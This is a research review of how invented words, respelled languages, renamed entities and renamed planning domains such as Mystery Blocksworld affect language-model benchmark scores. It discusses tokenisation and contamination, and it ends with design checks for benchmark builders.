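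Larger models distinguish real words from invented strings internally. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that a model's internal state at the last token of a string can be used to tell whether the string is a real word, especially in the middle layers. This worked for several models with roughly seven billion parameters, and also for English-like strings from the ARC database. A pseudoword is therefore not equivalent to a real word the model knows little about, and some of the drop in a score may come from that difference.

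Models that read characters avoid uneven splitting, but they need more computation. Clark, Garrette and colleagues (2021) point out in *CANINE* that a token averages about four characters, so a text becomes about four times as long, and some of the computation grows with the square of the length. They built a model that compresses the characters before most of the processing, but most language models still use tokenisers.

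### What endings, pieces and sounds give away

Parts of a pseudoword can carry meaning. The "etta" in "mesetta" is an Italian ending for small things, so the string suggests something small even to a model that has never seen it. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which David Haslett found that language models overestimate the similarity of two items that share a token. For example, models overestimated the similarity of the Chinese characters for "camel" and "tailbone", which are unrelated but share their first token.

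Grammatical endings can give away much more. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) tested how many example sentences must be added to a model's pretraining data before it can judge sentences with a new word. With nouns modelled on "wug", the models mostly got more than 80% to 90% of the judgements right with no examples. The likely reason is the plural "s", which shows whether a noun is singular or plural even if the noun is new. The researchers got similar results when they put endings on arbitrary tags. The high scores therefore probably reflect what the models already knew about "s" rather than anything they learned from the examples.

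In a test of word endings, by contrast, the researcher wants to measure this knowledge. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives models an invented root and a list of affixes and asks them to attach the affixes in the right order. It generates the roots from each language's letter frequencies and sound rules, so that a root takes the same endings as the real one it replaces. This matters in a language like Turkish, where the vowels in an ending depend on those in the root. If the root were a random string, there might not be a single correct answer.

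Models that have learned a pattern don't necessarily extend it as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) used invented Spanish verbs from an earlier experiment in which 107 native speakers saw two forms of a verb and supplied a third. Models that read characters learned the irregular pattern in real verbs, but none applied it to the invented ones as the speakers had. In *Community size*, models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is. A plausible reason is that larger communities produce more text. Even when a word is invented, a model has still been exposed to the language's endings.

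Affixes can also mislead models. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) tested whether an affix alone conveys negation to a model by attaching 80 affixes, half of them negative, to 11 invented adjectives. It also examined real words whose first or last token happens to look like a negative affix. A model could similarly mistake a random string beginning with "un" for a negated word.

A pseudoword's sounds can also hint at a meaning. Several English words that begin with "gl", such as "glitter" and "glow", have to do with shining, so a reader might guess that an invented "gl" word does too. To find out whether language models make such guesses, Chen and colleagues used two earlier experiments with Italian speakers. In one, 60 people saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning, for example "enfi" or "mavinchi". A typical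 item split them about 70 to 30, but the same items produced agreement in different halves of the group, so their intuitions were weak but not random.

An older program, fastText, which represents a word by its overlapping letter sequences, matched 66% of the individual choices. This is close to the maximum of about 70%, which would come from always giving the majority answer. Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, matched 49% to 59%, and guessing would match 50%. Only one model, trained mainly on Italian and English, was reliably above chance, and only with one of two prompts. When the choice was between two real words for one pseudoword, the other four models reached 58% to 60% with their better prompt, about the same as fastText.

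Sound symbolism therefore seems to be a smaller problem than endings for tests of language models. But the models tested are no longer current, and most were trained mainly on English. The experimenters had also used fastText to choose the items, which gave that model an advantage.

### How much meaning survives in nonsense

Even after a word's meaning is removed, models can learn a surprising amount from the rest of the sentence. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in various texts with invented strings, keeping words like "the" and "with" and endings like "-ed". On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything, but when it appeared in a longer nonsense passage, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence, "He dragged a second chair", came from an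 unpublished text, so the model could not have memorised it.

A further test replaced every content word in a legal passage with the word BLANK, leaving only word endings and function words. Gemini 3 Pro still worked out that the passage was about federal law overriding state law. It mistook the example, labels on hearing aids, for warnings on cigarette packets, but it correctly named Massachusetts as the state, although nothing in the prompt pointed to it. The model may have read the passage before, or it may have known about the state's dispute over tobacco advertising, which reached the US Supreme Court in 2001. Either way, removing the content words did not stop it from using what it had learned in pretraining.

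The method works less well when the details matter. A model turned a disguised Reddit post about whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw into a question about the safety of MSG. With a hint, it came closer, guessing Dutch smoked beef. After ten minutes of playing *The Gostak*, a text adventure written in invented words, a model could define many of the words only vaguely, as some kind of action or interaction.

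Models also remain sensitive to grammar to some extent when every word is invented. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared grammars that follow the structure of phrases with artificial ones that depend only on word order. With English words, models did better on the phrase-based grammars. With invented words, this advantage shrank, but all the models still had it.

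Using a pseudoword controls for what a model already knew about a word, but the test sentence can still give clues about it. This affects how to interpret a benchmark like COGS. In "The girl saw the bahufowu", "the" marks "bahufowu" as a noun, and the noun's position after the verb marks it as the object. A capable model might write the correct formula from these clues alone, without having learned anything from the one training sentence that contains the word.

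### Checks for designers

- Look up every string in dictionaries of several languages and on the web, to catch words like "moggie" and "tensus".
- Discard strings that are one letter away from a real word, since a model may read them as misspellings.
- Search the pretraining data if it is public. If it isn't, use long strings and generate new ones for each study, because published ones end up in training data.
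- Run the strings through the tokeniser of every model in the comparison. Match the number of tokens to that of the words they replace, and read the pieces for hidden words and affixes.
- Test the model before it has seen any examples of the new words. A score above chance means that endings or the surrounding sentence are giving answers away.
- Ask people, and the model, to guess what each string means on its own, and drop those that attract the same guess.
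- If the test depends on hiding the subject matter, ask the model to translate the disguised passage back into English.

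## Do recent models do worse when languages and names are disguised?

The experiments on COGS and SCAN replaced a few words and finetuned small models. Newer benchmarks disguise a whole language, or every name in a large collection of documents, and test much larger models without finetuning them. Most of these models score lower on the disguised versions, especially when they could have known a lot about the original. The loss disappears in one case, when a model is given all the facts it needs and only the names are new.

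### How LINGOLY-TOO disguises a language

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The student has to work out the grammar and translate new examples. The puzzle contains everything a student needs to solve it, but a model may already know the language. GPT-5 can translate Welsh, for instance, so it could answer a Welsh puzzle without working out the grammar.

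To remove this advantage, the researchers respelled each language by swapping its letters with one another, treating a combination that stands for a single sound, such as "sh", as one letter. They also replaced the language's name with "Language X" and cut any details about places or culture that might identify it. The grammar stays the same, so the same steps still solve the puzzle, but the text no longer looks like the original language.

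A careless swap can ruin a puzzle. One of the 82 is about the Turkish suffix for "without", which works like "-less" in English. Its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word it attaches to, so "şeker" (sugar) becomes "şekersiz", but "tuz" (salt) becomes "tuzsuz". This pattern is called vowel harmony. Turkish has eight vowels, which form four pairs here, and the two vowels in a pair share the same lip shape and the same tongue position from front to back. The table shows what happens to the rule under a careful swap and a careless one, leaving the consonants alone for simplicity:

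| Turkish | Swapping the pair e, i with the pair o, u | Swapping only i and u |
|---|---|---|
| e or i, then -siz | o or u, then -suz | e or u, then -suz |
| o or u, then -suz | e or i, then -siz | o or i, then -siz |
| ö or ü, then -süz | ö or ü, then -süz | ö or ü, then -süz |
| a or ı, then -sız | a or ı, then -sız | a or ı, then -sız |

After the careful swap, the suffix still matches the vowel before it. The careless swap puts "-suz" after "e" and "-siz" after "o", so a student can't predict the suffix from the sounds and has to treat the choice as arbitrary. The researchers therefore swap only whole pairs.

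Each puzzle has its own rules for which letters may be swapped. In a Somali puzzle, the "t" of an ending turns into "d" after any of four consonants pronounced at the back of the mouth or in the throat, so those four may swap only with each other. Loanwords that help students start solving a puzzle, such as Nepali "pēnsil", keep their spelling. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the disguised puzzles and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

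Each puzzle has up to six disguised versions, making 6,995 sub-questions including the originals. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly, because partial credit would reward copying from the puzzle sheet. In a puzzle on Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, the sheet gives "kahma" for "iguana", and the correct translation of "your iguana" (plural "your") is "kahmanama". Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana", which has most of the right letters but gets the possessive wrong.

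The overall score is an average of averages:

M = (1/82) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here Mᵢⱼ is the share of sub-questions that the model gets right in question j of puzzle i, and nᵢ is the number of questions in that puzzle. Every puzzle has the same weight, however many questions it contains. For the disguised score, Mᵢⱼ is this share averaged over the disguised versions.

### How far scores fell

Khouja and colleagues tested 15 models, counting versions with different reasoning settings separately. The best score was about 59% on the original puzzles and 48% on the disguised ones. GPT-5 had the top score on the disguised puzzles, with 81% on the easiest level but only about 31% on the hardest.

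Models that reason step by step before answering did better on the disguised puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with this kind of reasoning and 30% without it. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31% on its high reasoning setting and 13% on its low one, though on the low setting it often ran out of space and returned no answer.

The researchers also calculated a stricter score that counts only a model's worst result across the versions of each question. GPT-5 fell to 29% on this score, and the researchers concluded that its reasoning is brittle. But some of that fall would occur even if the spelling made no difference, because a model's worst result out of six will be lower than its average whenever its answers vary between attempts.

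### Knowing the language or remembering the puzzle

The Olympiad publishes its past puzzles and solutions online, so the models may have memorised some of the answers. A model that had done so would lose this advantage when the spelling changed, and the drop would then be a sign of data contamination. To check, the researchers obtained five puzzles from the 2025 competition before anyone had put them online, and gave them to four models:

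| Model | Original spelling | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 10% | 8% |

All four models still did worse on the disguised versions, although none of them could have seen the puzzles in training. Leaked items therefore can't fully explain the drop on the main benchmark. The most likely additional cause is that the models already knew something about the languages, which is the equivalent of lexical exposure for a whole language. The sizes of these drops are very uncertain because there were only five puzzles, and the smallest drop is two points.

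Another experiment shows more directly that models can answer from knowledge. The researchers removed the example translations and other essential information from the puzzles, so that nobody could solve them by reasoning. They then looked only at answers that are hard to guess, excluding single digits, single letters and yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o still got 7% of these right in the original spelling, but only 1% when the spelling was disguised. In one case it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, got 2% right in the original spelling and 1% in the disguised one.

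These figures probably understate how much knowing a language helps on the full puzzles. A model that knows a language only slightly may be unable to translate a sentence unaided, but could still use what it knows to choose between two possible rules when it has the examples.

If knowledge of a language raises scores, disguising the language should lower scores more when it is common on the web. The largest drops fit this prediction, at 59 points for the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and 57 for the Italian one. Scores rose for some disguised versions of puzzles in Navajo and in Tadaksahak, a language of the Sahara. Khouja and colleagues used the number of speakers as a rough measure of how well documented a language is. At the two hardest levels, scores dropped significantly more for languages with more speakers, both for reasoning models and for the others. The researchers suggest that models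 guess when a puzzle is too hard for them, and guess more accurately in familiar languages.

This pattern is stronger evidence for the role of knowledge than the overall drop is. Strange spelling alone doesn't obviously explain why performance falls more in Japanese than in Navajo.

Majmudar and Filatova (2025) noticed a similar pattern without disguising anything. In *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, they tested OpenAI's o1 on the puzzles from LINGOLY, the benchmark that LINGOLY-TOO extends. The model got perfect scores on 19 puzzles, mostly in well-known languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish, but did badly on languages like Ngkolmpu, which has about a hundred speakers.

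Difficulty may explain part of this, since 15 of the 19 puzzles came from the three easier levels. It explains less well why o1 scored 48% on a puzzle about Afrihili, a language invented for use across Africa, since students averaged 89% on the same puzzle. Few texts exist in Afrihili, so o1 could not have learned much about it in training.

Disguised words might also be harder for models because the tokeniser splits them into unhelpful pieces. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya 23, a multilingual model, by putting dashes between the characters of the puzzle language or by making each character a separate token. Neither change raised scores, and they concluded that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop.

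Their figures leave more room for doubt than this suggests. With ordinary tokens, Aya's score fell from 8.7% to 5.0% when the researchers disguised the language. With dashes, it fell only from 5.1% to 4.5%. The gap nearly closed because the dashes hurt the model on the original spelling. This could mean that the model needs familiar tokens to recognise a language it knows, which would make the effects of tokenisation and knowledge hard to separate. Aya also scored so low that the result may not apply to stronger models.

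### The trial with 172 people

A strange spelling might make a puzzle harder even for someone who has never seen the language. To test this, Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people online who had a degree and spoke only English. Each person had up to 45 minutes to solve one puzzle, and half of them got it in its original spelling while the other half got a disguised version. The six puzzles came from the two easiest levels, which are meant for 10- to 14-year-olds.

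People averaged 21.7% on the original versions and 16.0% on the disguised ones, a drop of 5.7 percentage points. The evidence for a real effect is modest. A one-sided comparison of the two groups gave p = .041, while a regression that allowed for differences between the puzzles gave p = .059. Only half of the participants scored above the roughly 9% expected from random answers. About 15 people took each version of a puzzle, so the results for single puzzles are noisy. Scores fell from 28% to 12% on Kabyle but rose from 40% to 45% on Warlpiri.

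The researchers think the unusual letter sequences may have discouraged people. Those given disguised puzzles gave up slightly sooner, though the difference was not significant (p = .071). Whatever the reason, these people had almost certainly never studied the languages, so some of the drop in models' scores may also be unrelated to earlier exposure.

The paper gives two different results for models on the same six puzzles. In the main text, their average score fell from 45% to 37%, and reasoning models lost about as much as people did. In an appendix, the average over all models fell from 28% to 15%, more than twice the human drop. The two averages may cover different sets of models, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the main text is right, then on easy puzzles in obscure languages, the disguise affected reasoning models no more than it affected people.

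### Newer models on new puzzles

The newest models in the LINGOLY-TOO results, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from the second half of 2025. The best evidence about later models comes from new puzzles in their original spelling. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) reports how models did on the individual contest of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, whose problems they had not seen in training. Members of the official jury marked some of the answers by the rules they use for human contestants. Claude Opus 4.8 scored at gold-medal level.

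This appears to be fast progress. In the blog post *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, doctoral student yongzx (2025) had tested GPT-5 Pro on the previous year's problems and concluded that it could not. The comparison is loose, because that test used team contest problems and had no official jury.

The 2026 challenge also had a competition for small systems, which had to run on a single low-end graphics processor for at most 30 minutes. The two systems that the jury marked scored in the range of the bottom 5% of contestants. Some entries with 14 billion parameters beat models twice as large.

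*The IOL-AI Challenge* also reports that frontier models may have known something about some of the languages, but that this did not significantly help them. This result is compatible with LINGOLY-TOO's, despite the apparent conflict. Advanced competitions usually choose languages with very little text online, whereas LINGOLY-TOO's largest drops were in languages like Japanese and Italian. A single contest also has only a handful of problems, so a moderate benefit from knowledge could easily go unnoticed.

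Opus 4.8's gold-medal score on new puzzles in obscure languages is good evidence that it can work out an unfamiliar grammar from examples. But nobody respelled the 2026 problems, so the score doesn't show how much worse the model would do on a disguised version.

### SynthWorlds: the same facts under invented names

Knowledge of facts can raise scores, just as knowledge of a language can. A model asked "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" could find one document that says Reynolds was born in Vancouver and another that says the city is named after George Vancouver, or it could remember both facts. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built *SynthWorlds* to measure how much such memory contributes to scores.

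The researchers began with about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and gave every named person, place and organisation a new name. Each new name is of the same type as the old one, so a city gets a city's name. Related names stay related, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The researchers also shifted all dates by 39 years, which hides the real dates but preserves the order of events and the time between them.

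A language model then wrote more than 6,000 documents about this invented world, and the researchers made a second copy with the real names put back. They had the invented version written first because a model writing about the real Austria might add facts from memory, which it can't do for an invented country. They also told a model that the names were disguised, asked it to guess who or what each document was really about, and threw out every document it guessed correctly.

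The two collections have the same sentences and the same links between documents, so they differ almost only in their names and dates. The researchers call the difference in a model's performance the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P_R − P_S

P_R is performance with the real names and P_S is performance with the invented, or synthetic, ones.

The first task has 1,200 questions that require combining two to four facts from different documents. In the invented world, the question about Ryan Reynolds becomes one about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis. The researchers tested models with no documents, with one search of the collection, with repeated searches between reasoning steps, and with ten documents that included all the necessary ones. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for real and invented names, with the gap in brackets:

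| Model | No documents | One search | Repeated searches | All necessary documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 (21.4) | 49.8 / 24.4 (25.4) | 54.3 / 38.1 (16.2) | 88.1 / 90.1 (−2.0) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 (18.8) | 37.3 / 17.2 (20.1) | 46.8 / 38.3 (8.5) | 75.4 / 80.3 (−4.9) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 / 1.6 (15.5) | 41.0 / 20.2 (20.8) | 30.7 / 18.4 (12.3) | 66.4 / 76.7 (−10.3) |
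| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 / 1.8 (19.8) | 43.5 / 22.1 (21.5) | 38.3 / 23.6 (14.7) | 73.6 / 82.8 (−9.2) |

Without documents, the gap measures memory alone, since no model can know where the invented Derek Veylan was born. A single search raised all the scores but slightly widened the gap. One reason is that the search worked less well with invented names. For GPT-5-mini, it found 56% of the necessary documents with real names and 45% with invented ones. A model can also use its memory to make up for a missing document, but only if the names are real. Repeated searches narrowed the gap for all four models, although the two gpt-oss models struggled with the required format and scored lower on the real names than they had with one search.

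When the models had all the necessary documents, the gap reversed, and every model did better with the invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts distract a model from the text it is given. So these models were no worse at combining facts about invented people and places than about real ones. They did worse without all the documents supplied because they had more trouble finding the facts and couldn't answer from memory when they missed them.

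LINGOLY-TOO also includes everything the solver needs in the problem, yet there the disguise lowered scores. This is possibly because models have to break the unfamiliar strings into parts and work out what each part means, whereas in SynthWorlds they only have to recognise and repeat a name that looks like a name, in a document otherwise written in ordinary English.

In the second SynthWorlds task, a model has to get from one page to another by clicking links, within 30 steps. With only the links visible, GPT-5-mini reached 51% of its targets with real names and 20% with invented ones. Across six models, the gap ranged from 15 to 31 points. When the models could also read the text of each page, the gap shrank to between 9 and 22 points, mainly because the models did better with invented names.

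The models' written reasoning shows how memory helped. On its way to the page for the Brussels area, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. In the real world with only links visible, GPT-5-mini brought in at least one such outside name in 48% of its steps. A model has no such knowledge of invented names, and a page rarely explains which of its links leads towards a distant target. This task, unlike the questions, therefore kept a performance gap between the two worlds even when the models could read the same text in both.

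### Following rules that no language has

In LINGOLY-TOO, a model must discover the rules of a language and then apply them. Discovering the rules accounts for some of the difficulty. When Khouja and colleagues added an expert's solution steps to the prompts for two disguised puzzles, the average score of four models rose from 66% to 76%. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) removed the discovery step. They described invented rules in plain English, without examples, and tested whether models could follow those rules.

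They targeted a strong version of the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce surface patterns such as which words tend to occur together. They therefore chose rules that go against familiar patterns, so that a model relying on those patterns would get the answer wrong. They also searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, running each task 50 times per model, and tested Qwen3 both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

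In one task, every prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts told the model to ignore the list and write an ordinary story. Others presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. Rare pairs typically made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's invented-language stories and 0.2% in its ordinary ones. Since both versions of the prompt included the list, this difference suggests that GPT-4o was not simply echoing it. OLMo and Qwen with reasoning showed the same contrast, but the difference was not significant for Llama, which had no training in following instructions.

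This is good evidence that the models responded to the instruction's meaning and not just its letters. It is weaker evidence that they can use a new language, because a meaningless string of rare pairs would score as well as a story.

In a second task, models had to put an extra, irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", next to each verb in a text. Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings. When the researchers stressed that the two verbs should be unrelated, all the models chose less similar verbs, but they also produced the required pairs less often.

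The hardest tasks were two translations between invented systems, each with about 15 or more rules to combine. In the first, "-qw" marks the past tense in one system and the future in the other, so a model that copies the ending gets the tense wrong. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, which is a low bar. Qwen with reasoning sometimes gave the exact answer.

The second translation required answers in digits and punctuation marks that appeared nowhere in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Zimmerman and colleagues think performance fell because the models could no longer use familiar forms. But this translation also had a couple more rules than the first, so the test does not isolate the effect of the strange symbols.

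## Can a model recognise a familiar problem behind invented names?

Respelling a language may make a puzzle harder even for someone who has never studied that language, but planning problems allow a stricter comparison. A conventional planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so it solves a renamed task exactly as it solves the original. If a language model does worse after the renaming, the names must have affected its performance. However, some recent models have identified well-known planning problems from their rules alone.

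### Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld

In planning research, a domain is a type of problem with fixed rules, and a task is one problem of that type. Blocksworld is a popular domain in which the planner must rearrange blocks into given stacks with one hand that holds one block at a time. The four actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down on the table, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it. Each action requires certain facts to be true beforehand and changes some of them, so a program can check any plan by following it step by step.

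Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, published a benchmark that includes Blocksworld and a renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld. The table shows one action in both:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up a block | Attack an object |
| Must be true before | Block is clear, block is on the table, hand is empty | Province object, planet object, harmony |
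| Becomes true | Hand is holding the block | Pain object |
| Stops being true | Block is clear, block is on the table, hand is empty | Province object, planet object, harmony |

A plan that begins "unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A" becomes "feast C from A, succumb C, attack A" when its actions are renamed. Drew McDermott used the same idea in 1998, when he put disguised domains into the International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs could handle any domain.

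### Early failures

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 with the ordinary names, one with the misleading names and none with random strings. Of 50 people who each tried one ordinary task, 39 solved theirs. The researchers did not report giving people the renamed tasks.

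Differences in wording could explain part of GPT-4's drop. The ordinary prompt gave the rules in everyday sentences, while the renamed one listed the facts that each action needs and changes. But when both versions were written in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, GPT-4 still did much worse on the renamed tasks, solving three compared with 106 ordinary ones.

The renamed rules in the earliest version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) also contained a mistake. The action that stands for stacking leaves an object both in "pain" and not in "pain", as if the hand were both holding and not holding the block. Later prompts have the correct rule. The mistake probably made little difference to models that also failed in PDDL, but it shows why designers should run a solver on the renamed text itself.

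Ordinary language models were still failing the renamed tasks a year later. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that Llama 3.1 405B, the best of them on ordinary Blocksworld, solved 376 of the 600 tasks with the ordinary names but only five with the misleading ones. Adding a translation of the names to the prompt raised GPT-4's score only to 10%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 587 tasks with the ordinary names and 317 with the misleading ones.

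By then, however, the misleading names had been public for some time, both in papers that printed the renamed rules and in PlanBench's online code. As with "bahufowu", a model might have learned the replacements from those sources. So the researchers made a new version with random strings, and o1-preview's total fell to 224.

The drop doesn't show how much the published names had helped. A leak of those names would produce such a drop, but the new version also presented the rules in PDDL instead of English, and random strings may be harder to work with than words. PlanBench includes code for generating new names, so it is easy to avoid reusing the old ones.

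### New tasks with random names

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used new tasks as well as new names in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026). They generated 45 tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The domains include Blocksworld; Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares; and Transport, in which vehicles deliver packages. The tasks were much harder than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

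Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, along with worked examples from two other domains, and had one attempt without tools. A program checked every plan. For the renamed version, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, objects and types of fact with random strings.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
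| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won one of the 2023 competition's tracks, solved 234 tasks whether the names were ordinary words or random strings, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than that with the ordinary names and almost as many with random strings. Three years earlier, GPT-4 had failed on every five-block task with random names.

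Small differences in these scores are weak evidence, because each model attempted each task only once. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more with random strings in Spanner, a domain about collecting tools to tighten nuts.

Renaming also causes extra work that the number of solved tasks doesn't measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Similarly, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 111 seconds on those with random strings. A model with a lower token limit might have a larger drop in score on renamed tasks simply because it runs out of tokens.

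### Recognising a domain from its structure

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the familiar domain behind the random strings. In one case, it identified Sokoban from the grid and an action for pushing objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

If recognition explained its success, Gemini should have lost many more tasks in the domains it did not identify. The table adds up the results for each group, with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for comparison:

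| Domains | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified by Gemini | 104 → 97 (−7%) | 73 → 43 (−41%) | 50 → 12 (−76%) |
| Not identified by Gemini | 141 → 134 (−5%) | 132 → 109 (−17%) | 107 → 81 (−24%) |

Gemini lost seven tasks in each group. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its planning ability involves more than recalling known domains, and the figures support this conclusion.

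The other two models, however, lost a much larger share of their tasks in the four domains that Gemini identified, so renaming may do more damage there. Recognition could have protected Gemini in those domains, though it can't account for the 134 tasks that Gemini solved in the others. Gemini may also be the better planner. The researchers looked for signs of recognition only in Gemini's reasoning, and a model might benefit from having read about a similar problem without naming it.

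A model that recognises a familiar problem behind invented names can solve it with much less reasoning. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, 2026) gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, 300 four-block Blocksworld tasks under many different sets of names. A successful solution to a renamed task typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning. With one set of random strings it took about 2,000, because the model recognised Blocksworld and translated the strings back. The model solved 65% of the tasks with those strings, compared with at most 48% under any other replacement names.

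The researchers suspect that QwQ's training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. Even if the exact strings had not leaked, a model trained on descriptions of random-string versions of Blocksworld might guess Blocksworld whenever a problem had four actions with meaningless names. The structure alone was apparently not enough for QwQ, because the researchers did not see it recognise Blocksworld when the same rules appeared under other names.

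### Which names do the most damage

The choice of names had a large effect on QwQ, as a selection of the sets shows:

| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 96% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast (the published set) | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
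| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues think that names with related meanings are harder because the model struggles to set those meanings aside. The gardening and courtroom names fit this explanation, and "release" is close to the opposite of picking something up. The cooking names fit it less well. Misleading meanings can't be the whole problem, since the model did no better with invented words like "flixate" than with the published set.

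Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, separated the effect of names from the difficulty of the task, which they defined as the length of the shortest plan. An old planning technique estimates this length from the rules by ignoring everything that actions undo. Its estimates ranked tasks by difficulty almost correctly in all three domains, including a renamed Blocksworld, with an average rank correlation of 0.93.

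In another test, Qwen 2.5-72B attempted the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, with more of the names replaced by meaningless ones each time. It solved 27 tasks with all the ordinary names, 25 with a quarter of them replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them replaced. Renaming did not change the shortest plan for any task. With only 40 tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last scores, 52–80% and 26–55%, overlap slightly.

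The researchers attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the names. The names must have caused the drop, since nothing else changed, but their meaning may not be the only reason. The additional failures came from malformed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point. A model can produce a malformed action by miscopying an unfamiliar string, even if it understands what the string stands for.

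Names chosen to make a model fail can lower its success rate much more than random words do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make a reasoning model's plans fail, and used a solver to check that every renamed task still had a solution. In a task where an agent has to fetch a key and open a locked door, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83% of the time with the ordinary names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the trained model's names. The rates for OpenAI's o4-mini were 93%, 57% and 16%. The results with the trained model's names are worst cases and don't show how much an ordinary renaming would matter.

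The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the harmful names in a simpler task, about reaching a particular object, back into meaningful ones. It recovered most of the meanings, even for sets of names that had made it fail, and succeeded at a high rate once the researchers had rewritten the tasks with its translations. So a model can be able to work out what the names mean and still fail to plan when a task uses them. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 had gained little from a translation, but the task itself had kept its misleading names.

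### How "attack" comes to mean "pick up"

Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined how QwQ represents a word like "attack" once the rules have given it a new meaning. They recorded the model's internal state wherever its reasoning mentioned an action and averaged the results for each action over many tasks. They then subtracted the average for all four actions, which left what distinguished each action from the others. This let them check whether "attack" came to resemble "whisper" and "plant", which stand for picking up a block in other sets of names.

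The resemblance was weak at first, grew until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning, and then levelled off. Around that point, the model typically moved from examining single actions to building plans. Meanwhile, the representations of different actions became more distinct. The model was apparently coming to represent each action more by the rules and less by the usual meaning of its name.

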